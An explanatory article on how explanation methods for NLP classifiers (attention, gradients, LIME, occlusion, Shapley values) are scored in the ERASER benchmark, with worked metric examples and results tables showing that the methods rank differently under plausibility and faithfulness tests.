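# Why explanation methods rank differently under different tests: evidence from the ERASER benchmark for rationales in NLP

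## Rationales, explanation methods and the two things tests measure

In natural language processing (NLP), an explanation method scores or selects the words of an input text by their importance to one prediction of a model. People use these methods because a neural network's answer doesn't show how the network reached it. Different methods often highlight different words, so researchers compare them with tests that score the quality of an explanation. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark for this purpose, with several tests and seven English text datasets in which people marked the words that justify each label. The ranking of the methods changed with the test. Attention weights, a popular source of word scores, agreed best with the human markings on most of the datasets, but came last of three methods on a test of whether deleting the highlighted words changed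 the prediction.

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) includes a film review that calls an actor "one of the most exciting martial artists on the big screen" and praises him for dazzling audiences with his kicks and punches. The review is labelled positive, and suppose a trained classifier labels it positive too. A person asked which words explain the classifier's answer would probably mark "most exciting" and "dazzling". The classifier may have relied on those words too, or on "martial", because its training data happened to contain many positive reviews of martial-arts films.

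A rationale is the words someone offers as the reason for a model's output. It is usually a small share of the text's tokens, which are the words or parts of words that a model reads. The film reviews that Atanasova and colleagues used for testing averaged about 835 tokens, of which human annotators had marked about 56 as the rationale.

### Selecting words and scoring words

Some models produce a rationale as part of making the prediction. In this design, called hard selection, an encoder picks words out of the review and a decoder classifies the review from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, from 2016, the encoder outputs a 0 or a 1 for every token, and the two modules are trained together. The second is a simpler pipeline that trains the encoder to find rationales and then trains the decoder separately. They treat the resulting rationales as inherently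 faithful because the decoder receives no other input.

That seems right for the decoder, but the encoder still reads the whole review, and nothing in the design explains why it selected "exciting" and left out "flashy". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn more generally that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to be verified before anyone relies on it.

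Soft scoring does not change the classifier, which still reads every token. The explanation method assigns each token a number, so a review of $n$ tokens gets scores $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The highest-scoring tokens, up to a cut-off chosen by the user, form the rationale. When several soft-scoring methods explain the same trained classifier on the same review, any difference in their results comes from the methods. The reordering in ERASER appears in this kind of comparison.

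### How the methods compute their scores

Many neural classifiers contain an attention mechanism, which combines the token vectors into one vector by taking a weighted average. Using these ready-made weights as importance scores for the tokens is convenient but can mislead, because, as DeYoung and colleagues note, earlier layers have already mixed information from the surrounding words into each vector. A large weight on "artists" may reflect "exciting", two words before it.

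Gradient methods work on a token's embedding, the vector that represents it in the network. The simple gradient measures how fast the output changes when the embedding changes slightly. Input times gradient multiplies that rate by the embedding, by analogy with a linear model, where a feature contributes its coefficient times its value. Both methods give one number per dimension of the embedding, and the user has to combine these into one score for the token, usually by averaging them or taking the length of the resulting vector.

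Both methods fail where the output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at $x = 1$. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so $x$ gets no credit for the rise, even though it alone caused it.

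Their remedy is Integrated Gradients. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, which for text can be an embedding of zeros, and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the rest, so it averages ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the whole change in $f$. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

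LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the inside of the network. It makes many copies of the review with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the words still present. Copies close to the original get more weight in the fit, and the linear model's coefficients become the word scores. The fit can be poor if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the review, and because the deletions are random, two runs may give somewhat different scores.

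Occlusion is even simpler. It replaces one token at a time with a neutral value, usually zero, and records how much the output changes. This underrates redundant words. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 if the review contains "exciting" or "dazzling", and 0.5 if it contains neither. If a review contains both, removing either one leaves the probability at 0.9, so occlusion gives each word a score of zero, even though removing both would lower the probability to 0.5.

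Štrumbelj and Kononenko, in *Explaining the Predictions of an Arbitrary Prediction Model*, conclude from cases like this that a method has to consider all subsets of the input. The Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players, does this. A word's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output when words are added to the text one at a time, taken over every possible order. In the example, whichever of the two words is added first adds 0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.2. The exact calculation covers $2^n$ subsets, which is infeasible for a review of 835 tokens, so Shapley value sampling averages over a limited number of random orders.

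These methods can disagree even when they have sound mathematical justifications. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero for both and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value attributes half to each variable. The researchers concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

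This is awkward because they had turned to axioms hoping to avoid experiments, which they thought could not separate a bad explanation from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of altering the input. The axioms leave much undecided. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent taxonomy, points out that each proof singling out Integrated Gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Anyone choosing between methods therefore still needs tests, and needs to know what they measure.

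### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how well a rationale agrees with what people mark as the reason. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on for its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility more broadly, as how convincing an explanation is to humans. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats agreement with human-marked words as a common proxy for plausibility. Under either definition, an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) includes this in its definition and adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model is wrong.

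Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of the reverse, a rationale that is faithful but implausible. They trained a support vector machine classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. When they explained one of its predictions with LIME, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". No annotator would mark those words as reasons for either class. But the classifier probably used them, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class.

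If the software had highlighted "God" and "belief" in the same post instead, readers would have accepted the rationale and missed the fault. That rationale would be plausible but unfaithful, and systems that produce such rationales aren't hard to build. Jacovi and Goldberg mention text generators that learn from explanations written by people. These generators learn to produce reasons that sound good, but the reasons may have nothing to do with the classifier.

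The two properties need different evidence. One can assess plausibility by comparing the rationale with human annotations. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement for faithfulness, arguing that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out usefulness as evidence of faithfulness, giving the example of a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when the classifier is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, trust the right answers more, and make better decisions, even though the highlighting would misrepresent how the classifier works.

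Researchers can also test faithfulness by experimenting on the model, usually with an erasure test, which removes some of the input tokens and measures how the output changes. ERASER's two faithfulness scores are both erasure tests. Comprehensiveness deletes the highlighted tokens, and sufficiency keeps only those tokens. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley value sampling also compute their scores by removing words, so they resemble the test in a way that attention weights do not.

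An erasure test is only a proxy for faithfulness. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, it rests on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The classifier that needs only one of "exciting" and "dazzling" violates the independence part. If the rationale is "exciting" alone, deleting that word leaves the probability at 0.9, so the rationale looks worthless. But keeping only that word also leaves the probability at 0.9, which makes the rationale look perfect. Two tests that both aim to measure faithfulness can therefore give opposite results for the same rationale, even without considering plausibility.

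Sun advises treating such tests as specific diagnostics and reading them alongside other properties of the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg would also stop classifying methods as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must lose something, and a determined critic will always find an input where the loss shows. Jacovi and Goldberg call for degrees of faithfulness instead, perhaps for particular tasks or kinds of input.

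### The claim and the responses to it

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) write in *Order in the Court* that "the performance of XAI methods depends on the particular diagnostic tests considered". They use XAI, short for explainable AI, to refer to methods that divide a prediction among the input tokens as scores. A diagnostic test is any measurable criterion for scoring and comparing explanations. The statement is a premise in their introduction, not a result of their experiment, which asked whether the methods' rankings of tokens correlate. The works they cite for it include ERASER and a book chapter by Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018), *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models*.

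Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec list thirteen properties of explanations and explanation methods, including fidelity (how well the explanation reflects the model's behaviour), stability (whether similar inputs get similar explanations) and comprehensibility. The list gives good reason to expect that a method could do well on one property and badly on another. They write that LIME handles very large datasets efficiently but does not guarantee that its explanations are faithful or stable.

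They do not, however, score the methods on all thirteen properties and compare the rankings, which would have been hard to do. *Properties of Explanations*, a textbook chapter that summarises the list, says it is not clear how to measure all of the properties correctly, and Atanasova and colleagues found several challenging to apply in practice. So of the two works, only ERASER supports the claim with measurements of several methods under several tests.

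The claim also has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that a method's score changes when the test changes, which is unsurprising if the tests measure different things. The strong reading is that the methods change order, so one method beats another on one test and loses to it on a different test. This rank reversal is what matters to a developer who can show users only one set of highlights, because the best method then depends on which test the developer uses.

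Researchers have responded in three ways. DeYoung and colleagues favor no single metric and tie the quality of a rationale to its intended use, which then determines the choice of test. Atanasova and colleagues run each method through several tests and average the results to see which methods do best overall. Others evaluate the tests themselves by checking how often each one scores the more faithful of two explanations higher, and would then rank the methods by the best test.

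## How ERASER is built and how it scores a rationale

ERASER stands for Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning. Before its release, researchers tested models with rationales on different datasets and with different scores, which made the results hard to compare. DeYoung and colleagues took seven existing English datasets and converted them to one format, in which every example has a text, a label and a human rationale. They collected extra annotations for three of the datasets and proposed a common set of scores.

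### The seven datasets

Evidence Inference has the longest texts, which are full articles about randomized medical trials. A model has to infer whether a treatment, compared with another, significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it, or made no significant difference. BoolQ pairs yes/no questions with Wikipedia articles. Its creators had not kept the versions of the articles they used, so DeYoung and colleagues searched a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 for the closest match to each passage and dropped questions without a close enough match.

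In FEVER the model decides whether a source text supports or refutes a claim. The original dataset had a third label, "not enough information", which DeYoung and colleagues removed. That seems sensible for a benchmark of rationales, since examples with that label have no evidence to highlight. MultiRC has reading-comprehension questions that require information from several sentences, and the model judges each candidate answer true or false.

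The other three datasets don't come with a source document to search for evidence. In Movie Reviews, the model only decides whether a review is positive or negative. CoS-E consists of common-sense questions with five possible answers, and the rationale is part of the question. In e-SNLI, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither.

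| Dataset | Task | Average length (tokens) | Examples | Share of text marked | Evidence marked, according to DeYoung and colleagues | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Effect of a treatment in a trial | 4,761 | 9,889 | 1.3% | Enough; all for a subset | none reported |
| BoolQ | Yes/no question about an article | 3,583 | about 10,700 | 6.6% | Enough; all for a subset of the test set | 0.618 |
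| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative review | 774 | 2,000 | 9.4% | Enough; all in the test set | 0.712 |
| FEVER | Claim supported or refuted | 327 | 110,190 | 20.0% | All, more or less | 0.854 |
| MultiRC | Answer true or false | 303 | 32,091 | 17.4% | All, more or less | 0.728 |
| CoS-E | Choice among five answers | 28 | 10,917 | 26.6% | All, more or less | 0.619 |
| e-SNLI | Relation between two sentences | 16 | 568,939 | 27.3% | All, more or less | 0.743 |

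The shares of marked text are for the training sets. The table counts sentence pairs for e-SNLI. The main table in the ERASER paper gives a much larger number, 911,938 for the training set alone, because it counts premises and hypotheses as separate documents.

The length of the marked evidence also varies by dataset. A marked piece averages 1.8 tokens in e-SNLI, about 8 in Movie Reviews, about 31 in FEVER, and about 110 in BoolQ. A 110-token passage contains many words like "the" and "of" that nobody would pick out as reasons for the answer. A method that finds only the few decisive words in such a passage will therefore agree poorly with the annotation, even if the annotator would have chosen the same words when asked for only the decisive ones.

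### All the evidence or only enough of it

Annotators can mark either enough evidence to justify the label or all of it. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of 65 datasets with human explanations, illustrates the difference with a reviewer who calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste any more words on it. The two quoted words are enough to show that the review is negative. But the refusal shows this even without them, so an annotator marking all the evidence must mark it too.

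An explanation method has no information about where the annotator stopped. Suppose a review contains "great" twice and the annotator marked only the first. A classifier may well use the second, and a method that correctly reports this will score lower on agreement with the annotator.

DeYoung and colleagues dealt with the problem by paying for complete annotations. They hired two fluent English speakers to annotate the 200 test documents of Movie Reviews, which took about five minutes per review. Four medical professionals annotated articles for Evidence Inference, and each article took about 31 minutes and cost about $13. For BoolQ, three crowdworkers read each of 199 documents and received $1.50 per document. Each document took them 21 minutes on average, much longer than the researchers had expected, and they say the resulting low hourly pay was unintended.

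The new annotations suggest that the old ones had left out a lot. In Movie Reviews, the original rationales cover 9.4% of the training text, while the complete ones cover 19.1% of the text in 50 validation reviews. In Evidence Inference, the share rises from 1.3% to 4.5%. The exact ratios are uncertain because the documents and annotators differ, but a method tested on the original Movie Reviews rationales would probably have lost points for selecting about half of the real evidence.

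DeYoung and colleagues collected no new rationales for the remaining four datasets because they considered the existing ones more or less complete. Wiegreffe and Marasović dispute this for e-SNLI, where annotators had to highlight words only in the hypothesis for neutral pairs and needed to mark at least one piece of evidence for contradictions. Wiegreffe and Marasović also report that another research group expected FEVER's rationales to be incomplete. They conclude that judging completeness afterwards, from a general description of how the data was collected, is error-prone.

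Wiegreffe and Marasović object more strongly to the neutral pairs in e-SNLI. In one pair, the premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the hypothesis is that a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. The label is neutral because the premise doesn't mention whether he is running. An annotator can highlight "running on the sidewalk", but those words alone don't show that the pair is neutral, because the label depends on what the premise leaves out. They recommend against using human highlights with this defect to evaluate explanations.

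### How far the annotators agree

ERASER's measure of agreement between annotators is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of tokens on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The correction is large when rationales are short. If two people each mark 10% of a text at random, they will agree on 82% of the tokens, mostly because both left them unmarked ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$), and kappa will be zero. If they each mark 10% but agree on 95% of the tokens, kappa is $(0.95 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.72$, about the value for Movie Reviews.

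The reported agreement values run from 0.618 for BoolQ to 0.854 for FEVER, and DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement as substantial or better. The values are not quite comparable, though. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, the researchers compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator, which probably inflates the agreement. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the team annotated some documents themselves and compared their annotations with the existing rationales. FEVER's high value is based on only 24 documents. Evidence Inference has no agreement value because only one expert read each article.

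Agreement between annotators limits how well any explanation method can be expected to do. Compared with the majority, an individual annotator's rationale has an average token F1 of 0.617 on BoolQ, 0.654 on CoS-E and 0.871 on FEVER, on a scale (explained below) where 1 is perfect. A method that scored 0.6 would be doing about as well as an individual annotator on BoolQ, but much worse than one on FEVER.

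Agreement can be low even when annotators are careful. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that a text may have several correct explanations, and that a dataset with only one of them will unfairly penalise a method that finds another. But some annotation is careless. In one version of CoS-E, 529 different questions have the same written explanation, "rivers flow trough valleys", misspelling included, which they say probably came from a single annotator. ERASER uses only the highlighted words from CoS-E, not the written explanations, but the same workers were instructed to produce both.

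### Scores for agreement with the human rationale

A short invented review shows how the scores work: "The film is a dazzling delight from start to finish." It has ten tokens, not counting the full stop. The annotator marked tokens 4 to 6, "a dazzling delight". The rationale to be scored is tokens 5 to 8, "dazzling delight from start".

Token F1 combines precision, the share of the predicted tokens that the annotator also marked, with recall, the share of the annotator's tokens that the prediction found. If $h$ is the set of human-marked tokens and $r$ the predicted set, then

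$$P = \frac{|h \cap r|}{|r|}, \qquad R = \frac{|h \cap r|}{|h|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The two sets share "dazzling" and "delight", so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.57. On datasets where annotators marked only enough evidence to support the label, precision is unreliable for the reason given above. DeYoung and colleagues warn that recall on these datasets is also only a noisy measure of whether a rationale contains all the evidence.

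The second score compares whole spans, which are unbroken runs of tokens. DeYoung and colleagues thought that requiring an exact match would be too harsh, because one extra token destroys the match but usually not the meaning. They borrowed intersection-over-union (IOU) from computer vision, where researchers use it to compare boxes drawn around objects:

$$\text{IOU}(h, r) = \frac{|h \cap r|}{|h \cup r|}$$

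A predicted span counts as a match if its IOU with any human span is above 0.5. DeYoung and colleagues then compute an F1 score from the matches, as they do for tokens. In the example, the spans share two tokens and together cover five, so the IOU is 0.4. That is below the threshold, so there is no match and the IOU F1 is zero.

The threshold can make the score jump. If the predicted span moves one token to the left, to "a dazzling delight from", it and the human span share three of the four tokens they cover together. The IOU is now 0.75, so the span counts as a match and IOU F1 goes from 0 to 1, while token F1 only rises from 0.57 to 0.86. Over a large dataset such jumps partly average out, but a method whose spans are usually off by a word or two can still look much worse on IOU F1 than on token F1.

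The ferret software library for evaluating explanations does not apply the threshold. Its code quotes ERASER's definition of IOU but returns the overlap itself, so the first span would score 0.4 instead of 0.

Both of these scores need a definite set of tokens. For soft-scoring methods DeYoung and colleagues use AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. One takes the highest-scoring token as the rationale and calculates precision and recall, then does the same with the top two tokens, the top three, and so on. Plotting precision against recall gives a curve, and AUPRC is the area below it:

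$$\text{AUPRC} = \int_0^1 P(R)\,dR$$

Suppose a method ranks the words of the review in the order "dazzling", "delight", "start", "from", "a", followed by the rest. The top two are marked, so precision is 1 at a recall of 2/3. The next two are unmarked, so precision falls to 1/2. The fifth is the last marked word, which brings recall to 1 and precision to 3/5. Joining the points with straight lines, as ferret does, gives an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.85.

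The four highest-scoring words make up the predicted span from before, which had an IOU F1 of 0 and a token F1 of 0.57. AUPRC is higher because it takes ranking into account, and the method ranked "dazzling" and "delight" first. So the same rationale can look bad, middling or good depending on the score used, even when all the scores measure agreement with the same annotator.

AUPRC also depends on how much of the text the annotators marked. In a long text, a random ordering has an AUPRC about equal to the share of marked tokens, because precision stays near that share whatever the cutoff. That would be about 0.01 on Evidence Inference and 0.07 on BoolQ, so a reader can't judge an AUPRC of 0.2 without knowing the dataset. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), which explains how a language model classified 1,600 of ERASER's film reviews, avoids AUPRC for this reason. It instead uses the area under the curve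 of true positive rate against false positive rate, on which a random ordering scores about 0.5 no matter how much text is marked.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

None of the scores so far involves the classifier's behaviour, so a method could get a perfect token F1 by copying the annotator's rationale. To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues run the classifier again on altered texts.

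Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model $m$ assigns to class $j$ for the text $x$, where $j$ is the class it predicts for the full text. Comprehensiveness compares this with the probability after deleting the rationale $r$:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Sufficiency compares it with the probability when the model reads only the rationale:

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

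Suppose the classifier gives the invented review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Deleting the rationale leaves "The film is a to finish" and lowers the probability to 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.35. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the deleted words influenced the prediction. Keeping only "dazzling delight from start" gives a probability of 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10. Sufficiency should be low, since a low value means the rationale alone nearly reproduces the prediction.

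Both scores use the probability of the class that the classifier predicted from the full text, even if deleting words changes the prediction. If deleting the rationale had lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.30, the classifier would now predict "negative", but comprehensiveness would still be the fall in the probability of "positive", which is 0.60. Neither score uses the true label, so one can calculate both for wrong predictions and for unannotated texts.

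Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident after losing the rationale, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if those words were really the reason for its prediction. Negative sufficiency, which is harder to interpret, means that the classifier is more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text, perhaps because the other words pointed towards a different class. If lower sufficiency is better, −0.10 beats 0. Although ferret also marks lower sufficiency as better and gives −1 as the minimum, it lists 0 as the best possible value.

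The two scores draw on ideas from an earlier paper. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) sets three conditions for an ideal rationale. Sufficiency requires the rationale to predict the label as well as the whole text does, comprehensiveness requires the leftover text to predict it clearly less well, and compactness requires the rationale to be short and made of few separate pieces. Without compactness, a method could satisfy sufficiency by highlighting everything. ERASER's sufficiency score has the same problem, since a rationale that contains the entire text scores exactly zero. Highlighting everything would probably help comprehensiveness as well. The two scores are therefore meaningful for comparing methods only if every method highlights about the same amount of text.

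A rationale can do well on one score and badly on the other, as with the classifier that needs only one of "exciting" and "dazzling". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two scores can also put a pair of rationales in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four input features, whose output never falls when one adds a feature. Scaled to probabilities, the output for the full input is 1.00, and the relevant values are:

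| Rationale | Probability with the rationale alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The rationale with features 2 and 3 scores better on sufficiency, while the one with features 3 and 4 scores better on comprehensiveness. Both rationales have the same length and explain the same prediction, so the disagreement isn't due to length. This proves that the two scores can rank rationales in opposite orders, even for a well-behaved model, but a constructed example can't show how often that happens with real classifiers.

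Deleting words can also leave ungrammatical text, such as "The film is a to finish", that the classifier is unlikely to have been trained on. *ICE* (2026) reports cases in which deleting random tokens gave similarly high comprehensiveness scores.

Later researchers have sometimes changed the formulas. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) cites ERASER for comprehensiveness but divides the fall in probability by the original probability. In the example, that gives 0.35/0.90, or 0.39. The change matters more when the classifier was unsure. A fall from 0.50 to 0.15 is also 0.35 by ERASER's formula, but 0.70 after the division. A method that does well on texts where the classifier was unsure would therefore gain from the new formula, and the average ranking of methods could change.

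### From soft scores to a rationale

Measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency requires a definite rationale to delete or keep, so soft scores need a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues keep the $k_d$ highest-scoring tokens, where $k_d$ is the average length of the human rationales in dataset $d$. If the invented review came from a dataset where that average was four tokens, its rationale would be the top four words, "dazzling", "delight", "start" and "from". The annotator marked only three words in this review, but $k_d$ is the same for every text in the dataset.

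This gives every method the same number of tokens, so none can improve its score by highlighting everything. It also takes little compute, because each score requires only one more run of the classifier per text after the first prediction. Deleting every token separately, as occlusion does, would require 4,761 runs for an average article in Evidence Inference.

However, the human average is a somewhat arbitrary cut-off for a test of faithfulness. A classifier may rely on three words where a person marks a whole sentence, or it may combine weak evidence from across the text. With a cut-off of 70 tokens, a method that ranks the three important words first gets the same comprehensiveness score as one that ranks them 68th to 70th, as long as the other tokens make no difference. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that this approach requires picking one threshold, and they propose a second version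 of the scores that uses several.

### Averaging over several lengths

The second version adapts an image test from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015). The test compares heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image by their importance to a classifier. It replaces small squares of the image with random pixels, starting with the square that the heatmap ranks highest, and records how far the classifier's score has fallen after each replacement. If the heatmap is good, the score falls quickly. The average fall over all the steps is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

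ERASER does the same with tokens. It deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and averages the falls in probability. Percentages are more practical than fixed numbers here because the texts range from 16 tokens to several thousand. If $r_k$ is the rationale at the $k$-th of the $|\mathcal{B}|$ lengths, then

$$\text{AOPC comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}| + 1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\left[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\right]$$

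For AOPC sufficiency one keeps the tokens in $r_k$ instead of deleting them.

For a longer review of 800 tokens, the five lengths are 8, 40, 80, 160 and 400 tokens. If the probability falls by 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45 at these lengths, the falls add up to 1.12. The divisor is six, even though there are five lengths, so the AOPC is 0.187.

The sixth term comes from Samek and colleagues, whose formula counts the untouched image as step zero. The fall at that step is zero, so the term only lowers the average. ferret averages only the other five falls, which would give 0.224 for the same review. The methods rank the same as long as every score is divided by the same number. But a reader who compares 0.224 from one paper with 0.187 from another may conclude that one method is 20% better when the two results are identical.

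These lengths give the top of the ranking more influence than the bottom. A token in the top 1% is missing from all five shortened texts, while a token ranked between 20% and 50% is missing from only one. A method that ranks the most influential words first will therefore score better than one that ranks the same words lower, a difference the single cut-off could not detect.

On very short texts, different lengths can select the same tokens. In a 16-token text, 1% and 5% are both less than one token, so any rule that rounds up deletes the same token for both. ferret skips a length if it selects the same tokens as the previous one, so its average can include fewer falls. This is another reason to check the software before comparing results on e-SNLI or CoS-E.

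DeYoung and colleagues also calculate AOPC scores for random token orderings, averaged over ten runs, as a baseline. They need one because the scores depend on the classifier as well as the explanation. If a classifier's probabilities hardly change whichever tokens are deleted, every method will have low comprehensiveness, and only the difference from the random baseline is informative.

### Models without a faithfulness score

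In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues do not score hard-selection models on comprehensiveness or sufficiency, because they treat these models' rationales as faithful by design. They report accuracy or F1 for the models' task performance, and IOU F1 and token F1 for the rationales' agreement with the annotators.

It is also unclear what the missing scores would measure. The decoder receives only the rationale, even when the model is given the full text, so its prediction would be the same in both cases and sufficiency would be zero for any rationale, good or bad. Calculating comprehensiveness would require giving the decoder the text that the encoder rejected, which it never receives in normal use. DeYoung and colleagues add in a footnote that their reasoning assumes independent encoders and decoders.

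As a result, ERASER cannot rank all its models on one list. It scores hard-selection models with token F1 and IOU F1, and soft-scoring methods with AUPRC and the two AOPC scores. Task performance is the only measure it uses for both.

### A results board

DeYoung and colleagues took inspiration for ERASER from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two popular language-understanding benchmarks that had driven rapid progress. Both rank models by a single overall score, the average of each model's results. DeYoung and colleagues planned a leaderboard too, but wrote that it is "better viewed as a 'results board'" because they "do not privilege any one metric".

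ERASER's designers thought that quality depends on use, and they also had doubts about their scores. They call the measurement of faithfulness an open question and describe their metrics as a starting point, without claiming they are the best. Benchmark designers often keep test sets private to make cheating harder, but ERASER's designers released theirs, partly because they did not consider the choice of metrics settled.

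*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) combines the scores into one measure of overall performance, token F1 plus IOU F1 plus comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. It argues that a model's rationales should ideally both agree with people and be faithful. With ERASER's definitions, the invented film review would get 0.57 + 0 + 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.82.

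The sum is convenient for choosing a single model, but it gives the four scores equal weight for no clear reason. Moving the predicted span one token to the left would add 1.29 to the total through token F1 and IOU F1 alone. To offset that, comprehensiveness would have to fall from 0.35 to −0.94, which is impossible because the probability started at 0.90 and cannot rise above 1. In this example, the total depends far more on agreement with the annotator than on what the classifier did.

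## What ERASER's results show

DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset and explained its predictions with three soft-scoring methods: attention weights, the simple gradient and LIME. They also gave the tokens random scores as a baseline.

On five of the datasets, the classifier starts with BERT, a language model from 2018 that turns each token into a vector reflecting its context. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence in order, processes these vectors, and an attention layer averages its outputs into a single vector for the final decision. BERT can read only 512 tokens at a time, so for longer texts the researchers restarted it each time it reached the limit and hoped that the LSTM would compensate. They couldn't run BERT on Evidence Inference and BoolQ, so they used GloVe word vectors there instead. GloVe gives a word the same vector in every context,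 and the two classifiers that use it performed poorly.

### The ordering on each test

The first table gives AUPRC, which measures how well the token scores rank human-marked words above the others. It also gives the classifier's score on its own task, which is accuracy for CoS-E and macro F1 (the average of the per-class F1 scores) for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Classifier's task score | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
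|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.429 | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.471 | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.970 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.487 | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.960 | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

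Attention is the best of the three methods on five datasets, and LIME is the best on FEVER and e-SNLI.

On comprehensiveness, attention is last on all seven. LIME is first on every dataset except Evidence Inference, where the gradient leads. These are AOPC scores, and higher is better:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
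| BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

LIME also leads on sufficiency, on the same six datasets. But attention now beats the gradient on five datasets, although the gradient beat attention on comprehensiveness everywhere. For sufficiency, lower is better:

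| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.023 | −0.138 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.022 | 0.031 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

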